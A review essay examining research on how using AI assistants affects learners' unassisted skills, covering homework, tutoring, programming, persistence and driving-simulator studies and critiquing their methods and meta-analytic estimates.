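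PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) describes a working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu that followed the homework and exam scores of 26,811 secondary school pupils in central China for 30 months. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on assignments by about a third, but closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* (2026), the gap on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size. If so, an exam at the end of a practice session would not show most of the loss.

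However, these pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI. Following the same pupils over time helps account for differences that were there from the start, such as ability, but not for changes along the way. For example, a boy who loses interest in school in ninth grade may start using a chatbot for his homework and start failing exams that he might have failed even without the chatbot.

The study also relied on pupils' own reports of their AI use, which can be badly wrong. Rismanchian and colleagues cite earlier research on 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI denied using it.

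### New topics and later tests

Two experiments with undergraduates had opposite results. Both come closer to a beginner's situation because they used unfamiliar topics and tested the students again after a delay.

In Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, a subject they had no formal training in. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT as they liked. The others were to use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited everyone to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

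This is a larger effect than in Turkey and it appeared after a much longer delay, but the study has several weaknesses:

- Only 85 of the 120 students came back for the test. The two groups lost similar numbers, though not necessarily similar students.
- There was no test straight after the talks. Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the forgetting curves in the article start both groups at an assumed 100%. The ChatGPT students may simply have learned less in the first place.
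- Nobody checked whether the other group stayed away from AI. Any who used it would probably have made the difference smaller.
- Each student prepared one topic, while the test drew evenly on the whole set. Much of it may have covered material that students had met mainly in one another's talks, which makes it less clear how ChatGPT produced the gap.

The ChatGPT group also reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours in the other group. Barcaui calculates that the test scores of students who had studied for equal times would still differ by 6.5 percentage points. This adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model, because few students in the two groups had similar study times. The paper also gives the test statistic for study time as 4.92, but the averages and spreads in the same table imply about 11. The reported difference in test scores is consistent with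 its averages and spreads.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, provide the main contrary evidence, concluding that off-the-shelf AI can improve learning. In supervised sessions, 211 undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay on it, some with AI and some without. They took tests without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. The study used ordinary generative AI, unlike the special tutor in Turkey that withheld answers.

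How the students spent their time may explain the difference. Those who wrote the essay with AI worked for as long as those without it, but spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. In Brazil, the students with ChatGPT worked for little more than half as long as the others. The Turkish pupils could get full marks for a practice problem by copying a line of text. Students writing an essay in a supervised room have less to gain from finishing early, and those who have AI draft a paragraph may use the time to learn about the topic.

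The students who had learned with AI were also more likely to break the test's rules, which included a ban on using AI. Unless the analysis fully corrects for this, some of their advantage could come from cheating.

In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a pilot study with a custom chatbot, students later scored 1.7 out of 2 on material they had prepared with the chatbot and 1.5 on material they had prepared without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

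### How close this comes to never-skilling

The Turkish experiment meets half of the definition of never-skilling. The classes without AI show roughly how the GPT Base pupils would have scored without the chatbot, so practising with a chatbot that gives answers caused the 5.4-point loss.

But the experiment had no pass mark for competence, and the pupils without AI averaged only 32%, so many of them had not mastered the topics either. GPT Base may have kept some pupils from becoming competent and made many others slightly worse, but the average doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

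The pupils also weren't beginners. Their teachers had taught each topic earlier in the course and reviewed it at the start of the session, so AI replaced some of the practice but none of the teaching. A pupil who first meets a topic with a chatbot has less prior knowledge to rely on if she copies its answers. But she also has more to gain from a good explanation, which may partly explain the result of the essay experiment. The Turkish result could therefore understate or overstate the effect on beginners.

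The exam's timing raises a similar problem, because it came at the end of the same session. In the word-list experiment, effortful recall helped only on the later test. If the same holds here, an immediate exam would understate the harm from copying. Barcaui's result at 45 days and the slowly growing losses in China fit this, though each has the weaknesses described above.

The longer studies can't easily separate never-skilling from deskilling. Many students who took a college placement test in 2025 first learned algebra before ChatGPT existed, so lower scores on word problems could reflect either one. The ALEKS records don't track individual students from first learning algebra to taking the placement test.

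Other evidence is limited. Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools, reviewed the research in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) and found few studies of school-age pupils and no long-term data. Alp Sungu, one of the Turkish study's researchers, told Dolan for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) that much more work is needed on long-term learning. His study covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new to pupils.

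The Turkish study also did not follow pupils long enough to see whether they caught up. A 5-point deficit might disappear after a week of ordinary homework, or it might make the next topic harder, because much of mathematics depends on earlier topics. A school could find out by having all the classes practise without AI for a month and then retesting them on the same material.

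## What a learner misses when AI supplies the answer

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, for example by writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot to solve an equation. It is often harmless, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which it improved people's memory for new material. It becomes a problem when a learner offloads the work that the task was meant to teach. A physics student can use a calculator and still practise physics, but not if a chatbot supplies the full solution.

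An AI that gives answers could hold a learner back in four ways. She may get less practice at recalling and solving problems, have fewer mistakes of her own to correct, give up sooner once the AI is gone, or lose track of how much she can do alone. These differences matter because a student who has missed practice needs more of it, while one who is only impatient after losing her chatbot may be back to normal the next day.

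### Less recall and problem-solving

If people learn less with AI because they skip the thinking, how much they learn should depend more on how much of the work they do themselves than on how often they use the AI. Someone who asks for help after two minutes of effort should learn more than someone who asks at once, even if both ask equally often.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people tried to solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. After each puzzle, they saw the correct solution. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two groups could ask a simulated AI for help, while a third group had no AI. Everyone then worked alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random, and cost 0.1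 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

Wu and colleagues varied the price of AI help to change how much people used it without telling them how to use it. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. The researchers measured performance as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last stages, this rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

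That is the order we would expect if AI use displaced learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had only 124 people, and the difference between the cheap-help group and the group without AI passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last stage, all three groups were equally accurate. The difference in speed was clearer, with the cheap-help group taking 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without AI taking 92.

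Wu and colleagues then looked at when people asked for help. They built a statistical model in which each person has a "latent ability", meaning a level of skill that nobody can observe directly. Accuracy and speed are both imperfect signs of it, so the model combines them to estimate how able each person was in the first stage and in the last:

ability at the end = ability at the start + change

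In the model, the change depends partly on the person's starting ability and partly on her "solo share", the fraction of her time on a puzzle that passes before she asks for help, averaged across puzzles. If she works for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later, her solo share for that puzzle is two-thirds. If she never asks, it is 100%.

Among people with the same starting ability, those who worked independently for more of the 20 minutes with AI available improved more. One extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests to the AI did not predict performance after controlling for starting ability.

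This fits the idea that people learn less because they miss out on the thinking, but the estimate is fragile. Its margin of error only just excludes zero, and includes zero when the model also accounts for the price of help. People also chose when to ask for help, so someone who enjoys puzzles may hold out longer and also learn faster, without one causing the other.

Maier and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running a randomised experiment. They had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave only guidance unless they asked for the full answer. Between problems, a randomly chosen group saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills. The message cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by 51%. An increase of that size would take someone from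 60 correct answers in 100 to about 69. The message may also have made people try harder on the test, so fewer answer requests may not explain the whole improvement.

Doing less of a task doesn't always mean learning less. The undergraduates who wrote essays with AI spent less of their time writing, yet scored higher on tests taken without it. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work submitted better essays than students without AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. That 9% is probably fewer than ten people, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is still consistent with the puzzle study, where asking for AI help was not by itself associated with learning less.

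### Fewer errors to find and repair

A learner who works alone makes mistakes, notices that something is wrong and has to find out why. AI that supplies a correct answer removes all three steps. If losing these steps is what holds learners back, learners who use AI this way should do worst on tests of finding errors, and those who fix their own mistakes should learn well even when AI is available.

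The main evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment from the AI company Anthropic and its research fellowship programme. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio helps programs in the language Python do several things at once. In one task, they had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran.

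Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors in Trio code, understand what code does and explain the ideas behind the library.

Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% in the AI group and 67% in the group without AI. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

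The gap between the two groups was widest on the debugging questions, which covered finding and diagnosing errors, and narrowest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin expected this, because both groups had read plenty of code but only the group without AI had done much debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had AI.

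Fixing some of the errors taught programmers Trio's central ideas. Certain functions, for example, run only if the programmer puts "await" in front of them. A programmer who forgets gets a warning, and to fix the code she has to understand how Trio runs such functions, which the quiz also tested. The group without AI ran into many more errors of this kind.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

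| How people used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
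| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who had the AI fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and scored the lowest. They ran into errors but left the repairs to the AI. The people who asked the AI only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they fixed them on their own and scored about as well as the group without AI. Both results suggest that repairing an error teaches more than running into one.

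The two people with the highest average fit this explanation less well, since the AI wrote their code and they had little to repair. If they are typical, asking questions afterwards can teach what errors would have taught. But two people are too few to rely on, and all the groups are small. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been the ones who found Trio hardest, and might have scored badly without AI too. The comparison by question type is less reliable because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it before the experiment.

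Nine people in the AI group retyped the code that the AI had written, and they did no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted it. Retyping takes time, but it doesn't require the learner to decide what to write.

Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and roughly seven in ten had used a similar library. They were new to Trio but already knew how to program. Someone learning to program for the first time would have less knowledge to fall back on when the AI's code was wrong.

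The software engineer Goedecke accepts in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it. But he points out that they may complete more tasks and so learn as much overall, like trainees who read more scans with AI. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they learn the same amount in total by doing a third more tasks in the same time.

The experiment gives little support to this hope. The people who had the AI write everything scored 39%, so they would need roughly 70% more tasks to match the average of 67%, even if quiz points added up across tasks. The time they saved would have allowed at most about 30% more. Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model. Newer coding agents can complete whole tasks with very little human involvement, so people would finish more tasks but probably learn less from each. Shen and Tamkin expect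 such agents to reduce learning more, though they did not test one.

Other studies of programmers are less discouraging. Maier and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of coding experiments in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning.

### Less persistence

A learner used to instant answers may give up on problems she has the skill to solve. If so, she should skip more problems after losing the AI. Liu and colleagues tested for this in three experiments with 1,222 adults. They gave participants a "skip" button and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped chose not even to guess.

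In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had an assistant based on GPT-5 that gave the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Those figures probably exaggerate the harm. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems. But people with AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it. This left more people with weak arithmetic in the AI group.

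The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and basing the exclusions on those. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%. The gap in final scores shrank but remained, with 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for those who hadn't. The AI group also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7% for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

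Skipping explains only part of the gap in scores. Among problems that weren't skipped, people who had used AI got about 79% right and the others about 83%. People can also put in less effort without pressing "skip", by rushing a calculation or not checking it.

A third experiment tested reading. The 201 participants answered five multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, with or without AI, and then three more without it. People who had used AI got 76% of the final questions right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for those who had worked without it. Skips included answers given too quickly for the person to have read the texts. In this experiment, the difference in skipping was statistically clear.

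In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI.

| Group | People | Solved on final test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The whole loss seems to fall on people who asked for answers, while people who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The 37 people in the table who ignored the AI had practised in much the same way as those without it, yet they scored 12 points higher. AI help can't explain that difference, so it probably reflects who they were. People who wanted answers could have differed from people who wanted hints in similar ways. The groups had scored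 about equally on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test can't measure skill or motivation well.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. First, people may change how long they expect a problem to take. After a dozen problems that took seconds, one that takes two minutes feels unusually hard, so they are more tempted to ask for help, and each request makes unaided work feel even harder. Second, people who never struggle through a problem may not find out that they can. The experiments didn't directly measure either process.

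### Poorer judgement of one's own ability

People who misjudge their ability may stop practising too early or take on work that they can't do. If AI causes this misjudgement, we would expect its users to overrate their performance or learning, and to change how they use AI after feedback corrects the mistake.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that used questions like those on American law school admission tests. AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This shows that people can misjudge how well they do with AI. It does not show whether they misjudge what they could do without it, which matters more for a learner.

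The puzzle study shows that scores earned with AI help can mislead anyone who relies on them, such as a teacher or an employer. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle stage, when some had AI, to predict their performance in the last stage, when nobody did. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute, or about 6% of their actual rate. For people who had not asked, it was too low by 0.15.

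The prediction was the same for everyone with the same score, whether or not they had had help. But as with the radiology resident, part of an assisted score comes from the software and is lost when the software is taken away. Anyone who also learned less while using the help would fall further below the prediction. Each request in this study revealed one object out of six, and scores earned with an assistant that revealed whole solutions would presumably be more misleading. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says that programmers who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

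Learners can sometimes tell how AI has affected their learning. In the Trio experiment, the programmers with AI reported learning less than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. At the end of the essay study, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had used it. The students who had used AI came close to the true figure, while the students who had not used it expected too much from it.

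One possible explanation is that both groups answered after taking a test without AI, which could have shown them what they knew. But the Turkish pupils also answered after an exam without AI, and those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot still didn't notice that they had learned less. Age and the type of task may matter. When code won't run, a programmer can see that she has misunderstood something, but a pupil may leave a mathematics exam with no idea how she did.

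The experiment by Maier and colleagues is the best evidence that poor judgement contributes to the loss. Besides the messages about AI use, they tested a reward in which a correct answer earned 10 points with no AI or only general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full answer. They found no evidence that the reward changed how often people asked for answers or how well they did on the test, whereas the messages changed both. People may have cared little about the points. But if they had already understood that asking for answers would reduce their learning and had not minded, a message explaining this should have made little difference.

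### Missing skill or the loss of help

Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all tested people soon after the AI became unavailable. Low scores might therefore reflect annoyance or difficulty adjusting to the new conditions rather than lower skill.

This objection is strongest against the reading experiment. Adults don't become noticeably better readers by answering five multiple-choice questions, so the people with AI can't have missed much learning. Yet they scored 13 points lower, which reduced effort explains better than a missing skill does.

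For fractions, both explanations are plausible. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make the change in conditions more equal between the groups. They gave people without AI a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it before the final test. The gap in scores fell from 17 points to 6, but the researchers also corrected the exclusions in that experiment, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from the sidebar. Losing three familiar solutions is also a much smaller change than losing an assistant that can answer every problem.

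However, the people with AI had missed some relevant practice. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice stage. People without AI had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many people with AI had probably just copied the answer.

The Trio result is harder to attribute to frustration. The quiz covered a library that was new to everyone, and a programmer who has never learned what "await" does can't make up for it by trying harder. The participants also knew in advance that there would be a quiz. Frustration should lower scores by similar amounts on every type of question, but the gap was widest in debugging. That comparison was not part of the original plan.

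In the puzzle study, people who had received cheap help were slower at the end but just as accurate. This fits a lack of practice better than a loss of patience, since impatient people would be more likely to guess or submit early. They may also have needed time to get used to working alone again.

Losing AI doesn't always lower scores. The students in the essay study also lost access to AI just before their first test, but they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than students who had never had it. They may have felt the loss less than the people doing fractions because they switched to a different kind of task at the same time.

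Testing people later gives any frustration at losing the AI time to pass. When the essay students took another test a week later, those who had used AI were still 3.9 points ahead. The Brazilian business students who had used ChatGPT were behind 45 days later, when any annoyance at losing it would have long faded. So lasting effects can go either way, and the experiments with fractions, Trio and puzzles can't show whether theirs would last. A retest the next day, after a few warm-up problems, would better distinguish impatience from a failure to learn, because most of the impatience should have gone by then, but a programmer who had never learned how Trio works would still not know.

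Even brief impatience could cause lasting harm if it recurs. A student who skips the hardest problems whenever her chatbot is unavailable loses practice on them. After a year, she may be unable to solve problems she was at first only unwilling to try.

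## AI help that builds skill

In the study of 26,811 Chinese pupils, those who used AI for homework did worse in exams. The loss was mainly among pupils who finished their homework fastest, according to Contractor and Reyes, who compared their essay experiment with other research. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as pupils without it got the same exam scores, which suggests that having AI is not enough on its own to stop people learning.

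Fast finishers may differ from slow ones in other ways, such as caring less about school. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same AI tool and steering randomly chosen groups to use it differently. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised their later test scores. The gains ranged from about 0.13 standard deviations, when learners had to take notes, to 0.78, when they followed a structured sequence of prompts. In another, learners using a tutor designed as a scaffold learned no more than those using ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led learners to paste in questions less often but didn't improve their exam scores.

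Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain how AI can have opposite effects on learning. In the model, a student divides her effort between research and writing, and learns from both. If she uses AI as a tutor, each minute of reading teaches her more, so she has more reason to read. If she has it write the essay, her own work no longer improves the essay, so she puts less effort into both and learns less. The overall effect on her learning depends on which effect is larger.

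There is a good case that the danger lies in how people use AI, and that schools could prevent never-skilling without keeping AI away from learners. The six experiments support only part of this case, because they compare learners who all have AI and so can't show that any of them learned more than they would have without it. In Turkey, pupils with GPT Tutor did better on the exam than pupils with the ordinary chatbot, but no better than pupils without AI.

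*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI's effects on unassisted ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that the results are better where the learner does more of the thinking. The paper treats the learner's share of the thinking as a strong candidate explanation that nobody has yet established, because researchers can randomly assign only a tool or a set of instructions, not how much thinking people then do.

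### Three tests of a scaffold

A scaffold is temporary help with a task that the learner can't yet manage alone. AI help counts as a scaffold if it passes three tests:

1. The learner does the essential step herself.
2. The help shrinks as her skill grows.
3. She and her teachers measure success by what she can do without it.

The first test follows from how practice builds skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, a theory paper by Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), argues that a learner who leaves the attempting and revising to AI doesn't develop the skill.

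The essential step depends on what the learner is supposed to learn. In the essay experiment, 27% of the students who used AI had it both explain the topic and do some of the writing. On the test immediately afterwards, they scored 0.58 standard deviations above students without AI, compared with 0.34 for those who only worked with it. A week later, the leads were 0.28 and 0.24, both uncertain. These tests covered facts and ideas about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, so drafting paragraphs was probably not the essential step, though it would have been in a writing course.

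An ordinary chatbot fails the second test unless the learner chooses to ask for less help. *RelianceScope* (2026) found that students on a programming task relied on a chatbot as often for things they had already mastered as for things they had not. They seem not to have adjusted the help to their skill, though the paper suggests that they could have left the familiar parts to the chatbot and practised the rest.

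The third test is a demand on whoever runs the training, because practice scores alone would favour a chatbot that gives full answers.

### Why beginners may need more help

Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner can hinder someone more advanced. The psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the effect in a 2003 article.

When a pupil who has never solved an equation like 3*x* + 5 = 20 has to work it out alone, she tries one move after another while keeping track of her progress and her goal. That leaves little attention for noticing the method. A worked solution (subtract 5 from both sides, then divide by 3) lets her concentrate on why each step comes next. A pupil who already knows the method gains nothing from reading those steps. Reading them takes up her attention, and she misses the practice of producing them herself.

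Suppose beginners who study worked solutions later score 60 on a test, while beginners who only attempt problems score 45. More advanced pupils might score 80 after studying solutions and 88 after attempting problems. A teacher who gave everyone the same help would hold back one of the groups.

This complicates the rule "no AI for beginners", which some medical educators favour for early training. If AI explanations work like worked solutions, the rule withholds them when they are most useful and allows them once they have begun to hinder learning. The effect supports giving learners plenty of explanation at first and more unaided problems later, as the second test of a scaffold also requires.

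Worked solutions help pupils who study them and then try a similar problem, but not pupils who copy them. Their benefit therefore doesn't justify giving beginners a chatbot without guidance.

However, Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn from a draft because they can see what is good about it, which junior lawyers can't yet do. If so, beginners gain from AI that explains, and only people who already have some skill gain from AI that produces finished work.

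### Trials of AI tutors

An early trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), tested worked solutions with 274 adults recruited online to practise algebra or statistics. Each person answered three questions, practised on five problems and answered the same three questions again. During practice, one group could see full solutions written by ChatGPT, a second could see hints written by human tutors, and a third had neither. All three groups saw whether their answers were right and could reveal the final answer to move on.

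Only the ChatGPT group improved significantly more than the group without help. The difference between ChatGPT's solutions and the human hints was not significant, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT taught better than the tutors.

People took the final test without help, but it came straight after practice and repeated questions they had already seen. Everyone had finished high school, so many were probably refreshing old algebra rather than learning it. The researchers had also checked ChatGPT's solutions in advance and dropped the 32% of problems it got wrong. Still, AI gave people whole solutions and they did better on their own afterwards, which is hard to explain if seeing the answer always prevents learning.

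A more recent trial used AI that asks questions instead. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, tested LearnLM, a version of Google's AI trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. On Eedi's mathematics platform, pupils get help when they answer the first question of a unit wrong. Some pupils always got a written hint. The others got a live chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time, and a human tutor had to approve the messages LearnLM drafted. LearnLM's instructions were to guide pupils to find their own mistakes.

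| Help after a mistake | Right on second try | Right on any follow-up question | Right on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Only the last column matters for skill. It shows how pupils did on the first question of the next unit, which they answered alone because help comes only after a mistake. They answered it whenever they moved on to that unit, so it tests transfer to a related topic rather than long-term retention. Tutoring has a much smaller advantage here. Human tutors beat written hints by about 26 points on the second try but by less than 5 on the next unit.

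LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from −1.4 to +12.4. Its lead of 10 points over written hints is much more certain. But every pupil in the trial got help, so the results don't show how LearnLM, human tutors or written hints compare with working alone. A pupil could also have LearnLM in one unit and a human tutor in the next, which would tend to make the difference between them harder to detect.

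The trial didn't test LearnLM on its own either. Tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with no change or a change of one or two characters, but rewrote or edited others. They most often made edits to adjust the pace before a pupil became frustrated (44.3% of edits). Without a supervisor, LearnLM might have kept asking questions until pupils stopped answering.

This design does fairly well on the three tests. LearnLM left pupils to find their own mistakes, and a pupil who improved got less help because she made fewer errors. The outcome measure included questions that pupils answered alone.

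The choice of comparison group affects what a trial like this can show. Contractor and Reyes point out that a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor in university physics with active learning in class, in which students work on problems during the lesson. This is a harder test than comparing the tutor with no help, because active learning is a good alternative. Students could also decide how long to spend on the task, so the result reflects both how long they studied and how much they learned per minute.

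In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025), about half of 76 Italian high school students did their English homework as a conversation with GPT-4 for eight weeks. They learned at least as much as classmates who did the usual exercises, and one group learned significantly more. But the classmates were free to use ChatGPT on their own, so the study did not compare GPT-4 tutoring with having no AI.

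### Steering learners towards useful practice

A tutor can also choose what a learner practises. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tested this in a driving simulator where the software and the learner share the steering wheel and pedals.

In ordinary shared control, the car follows a mixture of the learner's and the software's inputs. If the software's share is 0.8, the learner's is only 0.2. She may drive a clean lap without knowing how much she contributed, and so learn the wrong lesson from her own inputs.

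Proximal State Nudging instead tries to put her in situations where she is likely to learn. It takes its name from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The method estimates how much a situation can teach, such as entering a sharp bend at a certain speed, by subtracting two predictions:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

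If a situation is easy, the learner does well either way and the difference is small. If it is so hard that she fails even with help, the difference is small again. The software compares several possible paths, giving equal weight to learnability and to good driving, and steers towards the best. It also gives the learner more control where there is more to learn:

software's share = usual share × (1 − learnability)

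With a usual share of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software's share falls to 0.2.

Sixty people took part, 30 in a racing task and 30 in parallel parking. In each task, ten practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before practice and again in a final test only minutes after it, all within about an hour.

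In racing, people who practised with nudging cut their lap times by about five times as much as people who used ordinary shared control. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. But the people who practised alone improved their lap times the most, and the researchers had asked drivers for a fast lap. The nudged drivers did better than those who practised alone at driving smoothly and following an expert's line.

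In parking, people improved more with nudging than with either alternative. The difference was clearest from a starting angle that nobody had practised, where the gain with nudging was more than seven times the gain with ordinary shared control. This ratio is unreliable because each group had only ten people, and when one group barely improves, a small change in its result can double or halve the ratio.

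Srivastava and colleagues say that the method removes the trade-off between safety and learning. The racing result suggests that the method only reduces the trade-off, since practice without help still produced the fastest drivers. In a real car, giving up a few seconds of improvement to avoid half the crashes would be an easy choice. The lost improvement would matter more in a task such as homework, where a beginner's mistakes do no damage.

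The formula measures where help improves performance now, and Srivastava and colleagues also assume that this indicates where practice will improve skill. That assumption can be wrong. A chatbot that hands over answers raises a pupil's score most on the problems she can't do, and she may learn nothing from them. The method is meant to avoid this by handing control back to the learner in those situations. It could in principle meet the second test of a scaffold, but in the human trials the software used fixed estimates from earlier novices, so the help did not shrink as each driver got better.

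### What pooled estimates measure

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* averages 132 results from 36 studies with 7,229 participants. It uses a three-level model because results from the same study tend to be alike. The average effect of generative AI is 0.499 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.63. An effect of that size would put the average student with AI above about 69% of students without it.

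That effect is very large for education. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes in which the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10. Yet six earlier meta-analyses of generative AI estimated its effect on learning at between 0.39 and 0.86. These meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

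The published analysis doesn't report how many of the 36 studies tested what students could do without AI, which is the main question for never-skilling. It compares the studies on seven features, including subject, length and teaching method, but not on whether students had AI during the test.

At most 44 of the 132 results, or a third, could measure unassisted performance. Of these, 24 are ratings by experts and 20 come from standardised tests. The other 88 are students' ratings of themselves, which don't measure this. The true number may be much lower than 44, because experts may have rated work that students produced with AI. Also, 34 of the 132 results concern motivation and attitudes, which are not skills.

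*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) shows how self-ratings can mislead. Over a semester of AI-assisted learning, only self-reported measures changed, while students' measured performance stayed flat. But the study had only 19 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in performance.

The standardised tests gave a similar figure, 0.55, so self-ratings don't explain the high average in the meta-analysis. Whether students had AI during those tests could matter more. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) checked this for programming courses in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. Across ten studies, the average effect on exam scores was 0.14, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They then separated the studies by whether students could use AI in the exam.

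| AI in the exam | Studies | Average effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Not allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The overall average of 0.14 describes neither group, because it mixes assisted performance, which rose a great deal, with unassisted performance, which apparently didn't change. Three studies is a small sample, and they may differ from the other seven in ways besides the exam rules. But if the 0.499 for higher education comes from a similar mixture, much of that figure may have little to do with skill.

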